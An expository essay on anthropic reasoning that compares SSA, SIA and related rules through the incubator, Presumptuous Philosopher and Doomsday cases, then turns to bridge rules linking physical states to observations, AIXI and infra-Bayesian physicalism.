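As in the earlier comparison with FNC, the size of the class cancels in the second line if the class includes everyone who could have had my data. Neal suspects that if the class makes no difference, the reasoning can be described more clearly. One option is to leave the class out and weight each world by the number of observers in it who have my data. Put this way, SIA does not generally favor theories with more observers, since a trillion extra beings add no weight to a theory if all of them can tell that they are not me.

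In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom describes a case in which the two rules disagree. In an otherwise empty world, a machine called the incubator tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine creates one man, who has a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The rooms are dark at first, and then the lights come on. Everyone knows the setup.

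| Rule | Credence in tails, in the dark | Credence in tails, after seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the beard | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SSA | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Bostrom shows that the first row is incoherent, although it looks sensible because the coin is fair. A man in the dark knows that seeing a white beard would rule out tails, so seeing a black beard, the only other possibility, has to raise his credence in tails. He can therefore have a credence of 1/2 before the lights come on or after seeing a black beard, but not both.

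The choice between SIA and SSA matters more when the numbers are larger. Suppose that after heads the machine creates one man with a black beard and 999,999 with white beards. Under SIA, a man in the dark gives tails a probability of about one in a million. Under SSA, a man who sees that his beard is black gives tails a probability of about 99.9999%. The best-known objection to SIA comes from applying the first calculation to the universe, and the best-known objection to SSA comes from applying the second to human history.

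### Prisoners and emeralds

Bostrom begins his case for the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with a dungeon of one hundred cells, each holding one prisoner. The prisoners all know that ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. Most people agree that a prisoner should be 90% confident that his cell is blue. If every prisoner bets on blue, 90% of them win, but if they each choose a color by tossing a coin, only about half do.

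Bostrom admits that counting winners is not enough. Everyone would win by following a list that correctly assigned red to Harry Smith, blue to Geraldine Truman and so on, but the prisoners can't tell this list from the wrong ones. They could also win 90% of their bets by being certain of blue. But then they would accept a bet on blue at any odds, and a prisoner who stepped out of a red cell could never learn by Bayes' rule that it was red. If the prisoners all have the same credence in blue, it must be 90% to protect them from a set of bets on which they are sure to lose money as a group. This holds even if nobody put the prisoners in their cells at random and they have been there since the beginning of the world.

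John Leslie extends the reference class with two examples. In the first, three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand in a later century. Someone who has an emerald and does not know which century it is should bet on the later one, so people who live at different times can belong to the same class. In the second, planners rear three humans of one sex and, centuries later, five thousand of the other. A woman who learns that she is one of these people should be almost certain that the larger batch was female. Leslie rejects the objection that her genes would have made her female whichever batch was larger.

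These are good reasons to treat oneself as a sample, but they do not favour SSA alone over SSA with SIA. In each example, the number of people is the same on every hypothesis, so SIA multiplies all the priors by the same amount and changes nothing. The rules differ only when the number of observers is uncertain. Bostrom rejects SIA in those cases, mainly because of a thought experiment about cosmology.

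### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well. Theory A predicts about ten trillion intelligent species in the universe, and theory B predicts about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA considers theory A a trillion times more likely. If an experiment then appears to refute theory A, the philosopher still believes it, because the chance of fraud, incompetence or bad luck in the laboratory is much higher than one in a trillion. It seems absurd that anyone could settle a question in cosmology this way without astronomical observations.

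In *The Noonday Argument*, Lacki (2021) considers an immortal Sleeping Beauty who wakes once if a coin lands heads and on a trillion days if it lands tails. Under SIA, it is hard to see how the experimenters could ever convince her that the coin had landed heads, even if they came into the room and told her.

But SSA faces a presumptuous philosopher problem too. Suppose we know the Earth is at the centre of a finite universe, and two theories disagree about how far the universe extends. Everyone who lives elsewhere can tell that they are not at the centre. The number of observers with our data is the same on both theories, so SIA favours neither. If the reference class is all observers, however, we make up a much smaller share of it in the larger universe. A philosopher who accepts SSA would then be confident, without checking how far the universe extends, that it is small.

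Neal argues that the original story combines two questions. If the theories differ in how densely intelligent species occur but not in the size of the universe, he thinks SIA gives the right answer. If they differ in the size of the universe, he thinks the story supports no clear conclusion. To defend the first claim, he generalises his test of Beauty and the Prince, who share all their information and so ought to agree.

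Suppose theories A and B start out equally likely. There are 100 humans under either theory, but 100 aliens under A and only 10 under B. Humans and aliens write to each other in pairs, with as many pairs as the numbers allow and nobody in more than one. After a human and an alien have told each other everything they know, each works out the odds of A against B.

| Rule | Human's odds of A to B | Alien's odds of A to B |
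|---|---|---|
| SSA, with one's own species as the class | 10 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| SSA, with both species as the class | 5.5 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 |
| SSA with SIA, using either class | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

In the first row, the human was certain to have a correspondent under theory A but had only a 1/10 chance of having one under theory B, while the alien was certain to have one under both. People who use SSA can avoid such disagreements by adopting a reference class that includes everyone they ought to agree with, but they would have to know in advance who those people are. People who also use SIA agree whichever reference class they choose.

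Stuart Armstrong gives another argument for SIA by comparing death with never having existed. Suppose a machine creates ten men in the dark, one with a black beard and nine with white beards. It then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine kills the nine men with white beards, and if it lands tails, the machine kills the man with the black beard. An hour later, a bell signals to the survivors that the killing is over. Before the toss, each man's credence that he has a black beard should be 1/10. Each man has a 1/2 chance of surviving whatever the color of his beard, so a survivor's credence should still be 1/10. A survivor has a black beard if and only if the coin landed heads, so his credence in heads should also be 1/10.

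Now suppose the machine tosses the coin first and creates only the men who would have survived. SIA again gives heads a probability of 1/10, but SSA gives it 1/2. It is hard to see why a survivor's probability for heads should depend on whether the others died an hour ago or never existed. A defender of SSA could reply that in the first version every man existed before the toss and might have died, whereas nobody can find out that he was never created. But that reply already looks weak in light of the firing squad and Sailor's Child cases.

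These arguments make SIA's answer to the Presumptuous Philosopher easier to accept, at least when the theories differ only in how densely observers occur. The harder problem is that the weight SIA gives a theory grows without limit as the number of observers like me increases. If a theory implies infinitely many such observers, SIA gives it all the probability, however small its prior. SIA can't compare two such theories, because d is infinite for both.

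### The Doomsday Argument

The Doomsday Argument, which Leslie attributes to the physicist Brandon Carter, is SSA's equivalent of the Presumptuous Philosopher. About 109 billion humans have been born. Suppose I think there is a 10% chance that humanity will end after 200 billion people have lived, and a 90% chance that it will last until 200 trillion have. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, my birth rank has a likelihood of one in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and one in 200 trillion on the second. My rank is therefore a thousand times as likely if humanity ends early, which raises the probability of an early end from 10% to about 99%. SIA also multiplies each prior by the total number of humans under that hypothesis, which brings the probability back to 10%.

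In a popular version of the argument, J. Richard Gott reasons that we are unlikely to be living very close to the beginning or end of human history. Lacki answers with the "Noonday Argument", a parable in which a teacher reasons that we are equally unlikely to be living very close to the middle. If we were exactly in the middle, another 109 billion people would still be to come, so the teacher concludes with 95% confidence that the number of people still to come is not between 98 and 119 billion. This conclusion is compatible with an infinite future. The Bayesian version of the argument does not depend on our being near the beginning or the end. However people are numbered, each number has a probability of 1/N in a history of N people, and the whole effect comes from dividing by N.

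Neal considers the Doomsday Argument absurd because its result depends on the choice of reference class. Bostrom compares this choice to choosing a prior, which reasonable people can also disagree about. Neal replies that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, while a reference class isn't connected to any factual belief.

In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom tries to avoid the doomsday result without accepting SIA. He samples from observer-moments, which are short segments of observers' lives, and allows different moments to use different reference classes. Suppose each man in the incubator world spends an hour in the dark and an hour in the light, and count each hour as one moment. If all the moments are in the same class, the moment in which a man knows he has a black beard makes up 1/2 of the class after tails and 1/4 after heads. The probability of tails is then 2/3, as before.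 But if this moment is the only one in its class, its share is 1 whichever way the coin landed, so the probability of tails stays at 1/2.

Bostrom thus arrives at 1/2 both in the dark and in the light, the pair of answers he had earlier shown to be incoherent. He defends this by arguing that the earlier argument left out indexical information about which part of his life the man is in. Once that is included, Bostrom sees no reason why the man must use the same reference class in the light as in the dark.

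The three robots from the beginning show why this is risky. Suppose a robot that has detected red may use a class containing only robots that know they have detected red. Every robot in its class then makes the same observation on both the one-red and the all-red theories, so the red light favours neither. Existential evidence gave the same answer, and Bostrom adopted SSA to avoid such answers when physicists measure the background radiation. He needs a wide class for the radiation and a narrow one for doomsday, and a reason for the difference besides getting the answers he wants.

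### Full Indexical Conditioning

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* combines a sampling step with Neal's detailed descriptions. Its rule, Full Indexical Conditioning (FIC), uses the probability that someone with all of Alice's memories exists and that she is the observer selected:

P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected | Alice exists)

The first factor is the likelihood under Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC). The second is 1/N if the reference class has N members.

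Neal mentioned a rule with this name in 2006. He imagined that everybody has a unique "essence" as well as memories, and in some sense knows which essence is theirs. He saw no need for anything so mystical and thought that people who believed in essences would end up accepting SIA anyway. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman avoid essences by treating the selection as a figure of speech. A contestant guessing which of three doors hides a prize can give each door a probability of 1/3 without believing that anyone chose the door at random. They similarly imagine a professor writing a program that analyses its user's memories and draws conclusions about the universe. If the universe contains N observers, the professor can't predict which of them will be the user.

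Their first example concerns the populations of two countries. Alice was born in Wales but has spent her whole life in a jail cell. She knows from books that countries exist, but she has never learned how many people live in them. Let W be the population of Wales and U that of the United States, and let ε be the tiny chance that any given Welsh person has all of Alice's characteristics. The likelihood is

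Wε × 1/(W + U) = εf

where f is the Welsh share of the two populations together. Suppose that Alice starts out treating every value of f between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so that the probability that Wales is the larger country is 1/2. Multiplying by f and rescaling gives a probability density of 2f. The area under this density from f = 1/2 to f = 1 is 1 − (1/2)², so the probability that Wales is larger rises to 3/4.

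SSA gives the same answer if the evidence is "a Welsh person was selected". FIC gives it without having to choose such a coarse description, because W enters through Alice's existence. The total population does not appear in the result, so Alice has no reason to favor a more crowded world unless her prior already linked f to the total.

Alice is wrong, since the United States has about a hundred times as many people. Someone from Monaco, where about four in every million people are born, would also give a probability of 3/4 that Monaco is larger than the United States. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman reply that every statistical method misleads people who happen to get unusual data, and very few people are born in Monaco. They acknowledge that the misleading data in ordinary statistics are usually hypothetical, while here some people really have them.

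In the incubator case, FIC gives the same answers as SSA: 1/2 for tails in the dark and 2/3 after seeing a black beard. Armstrong's comparison of killing and non-creation is therefore an objection to FIC too. FIC also leads to the Doomsday Argument, which Brewer, Lewis and Goodman accept. They apply the argument in reverse to the last human alive, who they say should reduce her credence that a great many people lived before her. They add that this would make little difference in practice, because she would know much more about the past than we know about the future.

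### How common life is

FIC and FNC differ most clearly on the abundance of life. Suppose the universe has N sites where life could arise. At each site, life arises with probability θ. If it does, observers follow with probability φ, and if they do, Alice is among them with probability ε. She therefore exists at a given site with probability θφε. FNC's likelihood is the probability that she exists somewhere, which is 1 − (1 − θφε)^N, or very nearly Nθφε.

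Nobody knows even roughly how large θ and φ are, so Brewer, Lewis and Goodman give each a log-uniform prior, which treats every factor of ten as equally likely, down to a very small lower limit. If the limit for θ is 10⁻²⁰, the prior probability that θ is greater than 0.001 is only 15%, because that range covers three of the twenty factors of ten. The prior is proportional to 1/θ and FNC's likelihood is proportional to θ, so their product is constant and every value of θ from almost 0 to 1 becomes equally likely. Alice can now be 99.9% sure, from her own existence alone, that life arises on more than one suitable site in a thousand.

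Under FIC, suppose first that we know the number of observers, M. Alice exists with probability Mε and is the one selected with probability 1/M. The product is ε for any M of at least 1, and zero if there are no observers. Averaging over the possible values of M gives

ε × P(at least one observer exists) = ε(1 − (1 − θφ)^N)

The table shows how the two likelihoods change in a universe with a million sites, with each set to 1 where θφ is 1.

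| Chance of observers at a site (θφ) | Relative likelihood, FNC | Relative likelihood, FIC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.63 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0001 |

Apart from the constant ε, the likelihood under FIC is the probability that someone exists, so FIC counts only against values so low that the universe would probably contain no observers. Conditioning on all of Alice's memories and then on her selection is therefore equivalent to conditioning on the simplest existential evidence, that someone exists.

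This seems more reasonable than 99.9%, but it brings back the answer that looked wrong for Katja Grace's two planets. If each inhabited planet has one observer, an observer who learns that she is on the left planet must assign a probability of only 1/3 to life on the right planet, although the chance of life there was 1/2.

Life on Earth seems to have begun within about half a billion years of the planet's formation, but FIC also implies that this early start is too weak as evidence to show that life arises easily. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman suppose that life starts at a constant rate on any habitable planet, and that a planet remains habitable for about ten billion years. The early start then fits best with a rate of about two origins per billion years. But it favours this rate over a very low one by only about seven to one, as long as there are enough planets for observers to exist somewhere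 on either hypothesis.

### Whether the reference class matters

FIC needs a reference class, and Brewer, Lewis and Goodman argue that the choice of class does not affect substantive conclusions. Suppose Alice is a sample from the United Kingdom and North America instead of Wales and the United States. The likelihood is then proportional to the Welsh share of this larger population. That share is the fraction of the larger population that lives in the United Kingdom multiplied by the fraction of the United Kingdom that is Welsh. Alice's evidence favours higher values of both fractions, and she learns the same about the second as if she had used the United Kingdom alone.

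They require the class to be at least as large as the question demands. If Alice wants to know what share of the United Kingdom is Welsh, her class must include the whole United Kingdom. If it includes only herself, the denominator disappears and FIC becomes FNC.

We can test this claim with the two theories used earlier to compare FNC with the sampling assumptions. Theory A predicts 8 billion humans and 92 billion aliens, and theory B predicts 4 billion humans and 6 billion aliens. The question concerns aliens, so a reference class of only humans is too small. Suppose also that both theories predict 990 billion animals, and that nobody is sure whether to count them as observers.

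| Reference class | Human share, theory A | Human share, theory B | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8/8 | 4/4 | 1 to 1 |
| Humans and aliens | 8/100 | 4/10 | 1 to 5 |
| Humans, aliens and animals | 8/1,090 | 4/1,000 | 1.8 to 1 |

The last two classes both meet the condition, yet one favours theory B by five to one and the other favours theory A by nearly two to one. Splitting the human share into a product of fractions does not help, because humans and aliens together make up 9% of the widest class on theory A and 1% on theory B. Enlarging the class is harmless only if the added fraction is unrelated to the question. That may be true of Wales, but Brewer, Lewis and Goodman say that dependence between such quantities is normal. They also present their argument as intuitive and leave a formal theory of reference classes for later work.

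The same kind of enlargement undoes their result about the abundance of life. Suppose the class also contains a fixed number, K, of other things, and K is much larger than the number of observers. Alice's chance of selection is then about 1/K instead of 1/M. The number of observers no longer cancels, so the likelihood is again proportional to θφ and we get the 99.9% again. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman can't exclude these things just because they aren't conscious, since they say that reference classes need have no connection with consciousness and that one could use the method to study rocks. They could sensibly restrict the class to things with memories, on the grounds that nothing else could use the professor's program, but the conclusion would then depend on where the class ends, which they set out to deny.

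What we should infer from living near the Sun also depends on whether we count individuals, inhabited planets or civilisations. The Sun is a G-type star, although the much smaller M dwarfs are far more common. If the count is N_G for G stars and N_M for M dwarfs, the likelihood of our position is proportional to N_G/(N_G + N_M), which counts against theories on which M dwarfs host nearly everyone. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman argue for counting individuals, since it is individuals that have memories. If they are right, our position might show only that civilisations near G stars are more populous, not that there are more of them.

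### The presumptuous solipsist

Lacki argues that unrestricted SSA leads to solipsism, the view that I am the only conscious being. Suppose I give solipsism a prior probability of one in a billion. About 10¹¹ humans have been born. The chance that a randomly chosen conscious human is me is 10⁻¹¹ if all of them are conscious, and 1 if only I am. The odds in favour of solipsism therefore rise from one in a billion to 100 to 1. Counting only the 8 billion or so people alive today still gives odds of about 8 to 1.

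Counting Bostrom's observer-moments instead of observers makes the problem worse. Lacki assumes that noticing one's own existence takes 100 seconds and that the average human life over all of history has lasted ten years, so each life contains about three million moments. My evidence then favours, by about 3 × 10¹⁷ to 1, the hypothesis that only my present moment exists, and even my own past becomes hard to believe in.

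Brewer, Lewis and Goodman mention the same result in passing. They write that if we use FIC to ask which beings are conscious, the fact that you are a conscious human is "weak evidence" that humans make up a large share of conscious beings, and solipsism is the maximum likelihood estimate. A maximum likelihood estimate is the hypothesis that makes the data most probable, and it can still be improbable itself. But a factor of 10¹¹ is strong evidence, so solipsism remains improbable only if its prior probability is extremely small.

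The prior may be small enough if we state the hypothesis carefully. Suppose that exactly one of the 10¹¹ humans is conscious, and nothing about the hypothesis favours any particular one. The prior of one in a billion is then split evenly among 10¹¹ versions, so the version in which I am the conscious one gets only 10⁻²⁰. The evidence eliminates the other versions and favours this one over the ordinary view by 10¹¹ to 1, which brings the odds back to one in a billion. Lacki suggests a similar remedy. It does not work against the Doomsday Argument, because every history has to begin with people who have low birth ranks, so no short history can contain only people with high ones.

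### Splitting theories into finer hypotheses

Lacki's own proposal, Fine Graining with Auxiliary Indexicals, splits every theory in this way into microhypotheses, each specifying what every particular observer sees. Suppose that an urn contains either one ball, numbered 1, or ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, with equal probability. You and 99 other people at a conference each draw a ball and put it back, and you draw ball 1. It is almost certain under either theory that someone would draw ball 1. But the people have names, so the ten-ball theory divides into 10¹⁰⁰ possible lists of who drew what, and you draw ball 1 in exactly a tenth of them. The probability of ten balls therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/11, and the calculation doesn't assume that you are a random member of any group.

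Lacki labels observers even when they are exact copies without names. In an infinite universe, we can call our own planet Earth 1 and the next identical one Earth 2. Our observations are then evidence about Earth 1, and if the measurement there does not match a microhypothesis, we cannot decide afterwards that we were on Earth 492,155. The label "Earth 1" plays much the same role as "I". Lacki allows such labels only when the theory gives every copy the same chance of each result.

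The other part of the proposal separates facts about the world from facts about one's place in it. Each microhypothesis has its own set of probabilities for where I am, and learning something purely about my location changes only those probabilities. In Lacki's version of Sleeping Beauty, the experimenters choose between one awakening and two by some unknown method. Beauty starts with a credence of 1/2 in each, and learning that it is Monday doesn't change this, because someone wakes up on Monday either way. The Doomsday Argument fails for a similar reason. A person with memories of 2021 can exist only at about this point in history, and she exists here whether the future is short or long.

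Lacki's answer changes if the experiment runs many times and both versions occur. Beauty then knows that about a third of all awakenings belong to the shorter version, so her credence that she is in the shorter version should be 1/3. The right credence can therefore depend on whether the same experiment takes place in other universes, which Lacki finds odd.

In the simplest form of the proposal, we judge each microhypothesis from whichever location fits the evidence best. This brings back the predictable shifts in credence that affected FNC. Suppose the experimenters say "heads" on Monday and "tails" on Tuesday, or the other way round, and Beauty does not know which. What she hears fits both schedules if there are two awakenings, but only one of them if there is a single awakening. Her credence in two awakenings therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3, whichever word she hears.

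To prevent this, Lacki's final version calculates a separate credence for each place where Beauty might be and averages them, with weights based on what she knows about her location. When she learns more about where she is, she changes the weights and recalculates the average. A hypothesis that lost probability when she was uncertain about the day can then regain it. Her credence in a single awakening stays at 1/2 when she hears "heads" and does not change if she then learns that it is Monday.

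Lacki acknowledges that this method is not strictly Bayesian. Learning that it is Tuesday would rule out a single awakening, while learning that it is Monday would leave its probability at 1/2, so before Beauty learns the day, she can expect her credence in a single awakening to fall on average. In Bostrom's argument about the beards, the same thing happens to anyone who wants to avoid both the Presumptuous Philosopher and the Doomsday Argument, because that requires a credence of 1/2 both in the dark and after seeing a black beard.

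## Linking physical states to observations

Applying any of the rules so far requires knowing whether a world contains my observation, or how many observers in it have my data. This was easy in the examples because they specified that their worlds contained robots that detect red or astronomers who read 2.7 kelvin. But a complete physical description of a world might list only the positions of particles or the values of fields, without identifying any arrangement of particles as an experience of red.

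Hypotheses are about atoms or fields, while evidence comes in a format such as "red" or "green". Rob Bensinger, in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), calls this mismatch a type error, a programmer's term for an operation on the wrong kind of data. A bridge rule connects the hypotheses to the evidence. Even a machine that examined its own transistors under a microscope would need one. It might find that each transistor has a positive or a negative voltage, but it would still have to work out which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its own data.

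### Cai and the tiles

Bensinger's example is Cai, an imaginary artificial reasoner that sees patterns of four colours and tries to predict the next one. With C for cyan, Y for yellow and M for magenta, Cai has seen

CYYM, CYYY, CYCM, CYYY

Cai assumes it lives in a closed three-by-three grid of tiles, each white, grey or black. A tile's next colour depends only on the tile and its neighbours to the north, south, east and west. Cai believes it is the black tile in the centre, and that the four colours come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

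Hypothesis A has a uniform bridge rule: black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. Under this rule, the north tile is black in the third pattern, although it was white just before and just after, so the laws of the grid have to produce that change. The basic law is that neighbouring grey and white tiles exchange shades. Hypothesis A adds that a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black, and that a black tile between two white ones turns white unless it touches a third white tile.

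Hypothesis B needs only the basic law. Under this hypothesis, the northern tile was grey in the third pattern. The exception is in the bridge rule, which makes a grey tile look magenta in every direction except north, where it looks cyan.

Both hypotheses fit all four patterns, but they predict different fifth patterns. Under A, the only grey tile is now in the upper right corner. The northern tile lies between that corner and a white one, so it turns black, and the eastern tile turns grey. Under B, both upper corners are grey, so the northern, western and eastern tiles turn grey.

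| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of the grid | Exchange of shades, with exceptions | Exchange of shades only |
| Bridge rule | One colour for each shade | The same, except for grey tiles to the north |
| Next pattern | CYCM | CMCM |

### Testing a world and a bridge rule together

The laws in Hypothesis A predict shades, but Cai sees colours, so the laws alone have no likelihood. A world hypothesis gives the next pattern a probability only when combined with a bridge rule, which links physical states to observations.

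This makes it possible to rescue a bad world hypothesis. If Cai sees CMCM next, a defender of A's laws can add that a white tile to the west looks magenta on the fifth occasion. With enough such exceptions, any laws can fit any data. Bensinger's extreme case is a universe consisting of a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each atom to some complex experience. The opposite mistake is to insist on the simplest possible bridge rule, under which whatever I experience exists just as I experience it. The physical world would then have to consist of objects shaped like my mental states.

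The prior therefore has to penalise complexity in both laws and bridge rules. If every extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight, as in a universal prior, and A's additional laws take ten bits while B's exception takes six, B starts out 16 times as probable as A. However, a bit in a bridge rule may not deserve the same penalty as a bit in a law. Bensinger lists the risk of setting these penalties wrongly as one of the awkward features of bridge rules in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014).

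Ordinary science depends on such a prior too. Someone who believes that the background radiation has a temperature of 3.1 kelvin could say that astronomers read 3.1 on their instruments, but that the resulting brain state goes with an experience of seeing 2.7. The theory would then fit what astronomers experience, even in a small universe without freak observers. But the rule linking brain states to experiences would also need exceptions for reading the printed results, hearing a colleague repeat them and checking them the next day. A measurement of 2.7 kelvin remains strong evidence because rules with so many exceptions have a very low prior probability.

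Bensinger argues against fixing one bridge rule in advance and never revising it, though that would be simpler. The objection is that nobody knows with certainty how perceptions arise from physical states, and that building a rule into a machine does not make the rule more reliable. People had to discover their own bridge rules. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood, and later investigators learned about neurons by examining the brains of people like themselves under microscopes. They had to trust their eyes while they found out how seeing works. A complete rule should also cover physical states in which there is no observation, and nobody can check that part by being in such a state and noticing it.

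### AIXI and its input stream

AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, needs more computation than any real machine could perform. Its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and print a stream of observations and rewards. It gives shorter programs more weight. AIXI discards the programs that conflict with what it has received, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

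AIXI's hypotheses are all first-person. Each is a program that either prints AIXI's observation or does not, so AIXI needs no separate step to determine whether a world contains that observation. Bensinger argues in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) that this places the reasoner outside the world it is trying to understand. In his terms, AIXI has a bridge axiom, which means it identifies its experience with a program's output and cannot consider any other link. It therefore cannot represent the fact that a particular physical object does its thinking, or that dropping an anvil on that object would stop that thinking.

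In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, proposes attaching a scanner that reports the state of AIXI's transistors, so that the best program would come to include a model of AIXI's hardware. Bensinger replies that AIXI would then predict the scanner's reports correctly but still expect its observations to continue after the anvil fell. A program that prints everything AIXI has seen and then stops for ever is longer than some program that prints the same history and continues.

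Some readers thought that this underrated the programs. One pointed out in the discussion of *The Problem with AIXI* that the programs can model whole universes, including states of the universe without the agent, even though they predict only the agent's input. Suppose AIXI controls a robot with a camera. A short program for the camera's data would probably simulate the laws of physics, find the camera in the simulated world and translate its state into pixels. The last two steps together act as a bridge rule, and the length of the code that finds the camera can also be used to weight different locations. Since different programs contain different rules, AIXI can learn which ones work. Its only fixed assumption is that its input is the output of some program.

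This learning also involves a limited number of mistakes. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), if a computable process without randomness produces a sequence of 0s and 1s, the number of wrong predictions made using a universal prior is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. If the bridge rule adds a thousand bits to that program, it adds at most that multiple of a thousand mistakes, however long the sequence continues.

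Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel give several replies to this defence in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021). One is that an agent can need far more attempts to learn missing information than the information's length suggests. For example, it may need about a million attempts to guess a password of only 20 binary digits if it learns nothing from a wrong guess except that it was wrong. A limit on the number of mistakes also doesn't make each mistake harmless, since a single wrong prediction about the anvil can be enough for AIXI to destroy itself.

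Their other replies concern the prior. Suppose someone throws a towel over the robot's camera for the first time, turning every pixel black. "If all the pixels are black, a constant of physics changes" is a short addition to a program that already prints pixels, so AIXI takes the idea fairly seriously. A physicist would find it absurd, because the laws of physics would have to single out one camera among all the objects in the universe. Kosoy also describes, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview with Daniel Filan, intelligent beings in a simpler universe who simulate the robot's life and write its camera data into an easily described part of their world. If this shortens the bridge rule by 100 bits, the prior favours the simulation by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. AIXI could then become almost certain that it was in the simulation, and the simulators could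 control what it expected to happen next.

AIXI also takes its own existence for granted, as Sober's prisoner did. It does not assign a higher probability to a theory of evolution for making the agent's existence likely.

The defence therefore answers the claim that AIXI has no revisable bridge rules, but not the claim that it gives them the wrong weights. A reader of *The Problem with AIXI* objected that if a better method of reasoning is a computer program, AIXI's hypotheses already include it. Bensinger anticipates this objection in his dialogue. Including a program does not help unless AIXI has a reason to rely on it, and AIXI relies only on short programs that have predicted its input. Bensinger proposes instead to look for the simplest lawful universe in which data like the agent's would arise, together with a simple bridge rule. He concedes to Xia that this proposal is still informal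 and that nobody has shown it would do better.

### Doing without separate bridge rules

Permanently separating physical hypotheses from bridge rules looks like dualism, the view that mind and matter are fundamentally different. If the world is purely physical, so is the reasoner, and a complete account of the world would include everything about the reasoner's observations. So it seems the reasoner should eventually be able to drop the bridge rule.

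Bensinger's answer in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* is "yes and no". A reasoner could stop believing in any deep division between its perceptions and its hypotheses and still need to treat them differently, because they do different jobs. Without hypotheses, Cai would see colours but expect nothing. Without perceptions, it would have a fixed picture of the world and no reason to change it. With both but no link between them, it would collect data it could not use. A single kind of representation is not necessarily the best way to think about the physical world, even though that world is unified.

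Bensinger knows of only one approach that might avoid having to link physical states to observations, updateless decision theory. An agent that follows this theory chooses in advance how to respond to every possible observation, instead of revising its hypotheses as evidence arrives. Bensinger says he does not understand the theory well enough to judge whether it solves the problem.

His argument shows that a reasoner needs some way to get from physical states to observations. But the reasoner might be able to derive the link from the physical description by a general method, rather than guess a new rule for each possible world. Kosoy and Appel try to provide such a method.

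### Searching a world for one's own program

Infra-Bayesian physicalism treats an observer as a program that takes the history of everything the observer has seen and done and returns its next action. Kosoy and Appel assume that the observer knows its own code. It considers worlds described from outside, as a physicist would, and checks whether each one runs that code and, if so, on which inputs.

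To make this possible, a hypothesis has to cover the results of computations as well as physical events. If someone types 7 × 9 into a working calculator, the number on the display depends on what 7 × 9 is, so beliefs about the display and beliefs about arithmetic have to be linked. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses 7 × 9 to explain what it means for a world not to contain a computation. In such a world, nobody would ever have multiplied 7 by 9, on a machine or in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid, and nothing that happened would depend on whether the answer was 63 or 42.

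This suggests a test for whether the world runs a given program. Suppose the program returns either 0 or 1, and the only thing it could affect is a lamp. The agent works out how the lamp would behave if the result were 0 and if it were 1. If the two cases look the same, there is no sign that the world runs the program. If they have no possible outcome in common, the world certainly runs it.

| Chance that the lamp is lit if the result is 0 | Chance that the lamp is lit if the result is 1 | Minimum probability that the world runs the program |
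|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.7 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 |

In the middle row, the lamp is lit at least 10% of the time and dark at least 20% of the time, whatever the program's result. Together, these account for 30% of the time, which could happen without anything depending on the program. In the remaining 70%, something must depend on it. Kosoy and Appel call the general version of this calculation the bridge transform.

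The agent must not already know the result when it applies the test, since it has to take both possibilities seriously. A single probability distribution is too definite for this. Kosoy says that with one, the transform implies that almost every program is always running. She and Appel therefore use Knightian uncertainty, in which the agent considers a set of probability distributions and doesn't treat any of them as more likely than the others. Infra-Bayesianism is their theory of how to reason with such sets. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected outcome across the set.

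To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent takes its own program, supplies a history that ends with a red room, and imagines the program raising its left hand or its right. If the physical world would differ between these two cases under the hypothesis, then the hypothesized world runs the program on that input, which means it contains this agent seeing a red room. The hypothesis does not have to list which transistors or neurons correspond to seeing red.

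The towel now causes much less trouble, because a law that changed when the camera went black would have to describe the camera in terms of particles or fields, which would make the law very long. Theories of the agent's origins also make sense again, because a hypothesis might contain no copy of the agent, so one that makes the agent's existence likely has an advantage.

### "Someone observed this" as a fact about programs

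The test gives a precise version of existential evidence. It replaces "someone" with the agent's program and "observed this" with the program's running on a certain history. Kosoy told Filan that the number of copies makes no difference. She asks only whether the program runs on a given history, because she sees no clear point at which one copy becomes two. Two servers in separate rooms may seem to be two copies, and so may two servers side by side, but it is less clear how to count a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or one that has thicker wires than usual.

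This matters for the three robots with identical programs. Their program runs both with and without red light if the one-red theory is true, and only with red light if the all-red theory is true. Red is observed under both theories, so the test favours neither, just as "some robot detects red" favoured neither. Thick wires give us good reason to doubt that copies can always be counted clearly, but they don't show that three separate robots count as one.

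Universes that contain every observation pass the test for every history. Kosoy and Appel reply that hypotheses describing such universes usually have little influence on the agent's choices, because everything happens in them whatever the agent does. Like updateless decision theory, their approach chooses a policy in advance, so a hypothesis matters only to the extent that it affects which policy is best. This may be enough for deciding how to act. But an astronomer who wants to know whether the background radiation is at 2.7 or 3.1 kelvin needs evidence about which world is actual, and a reason to ignore some worlds when choosing actions doesn't provide it.

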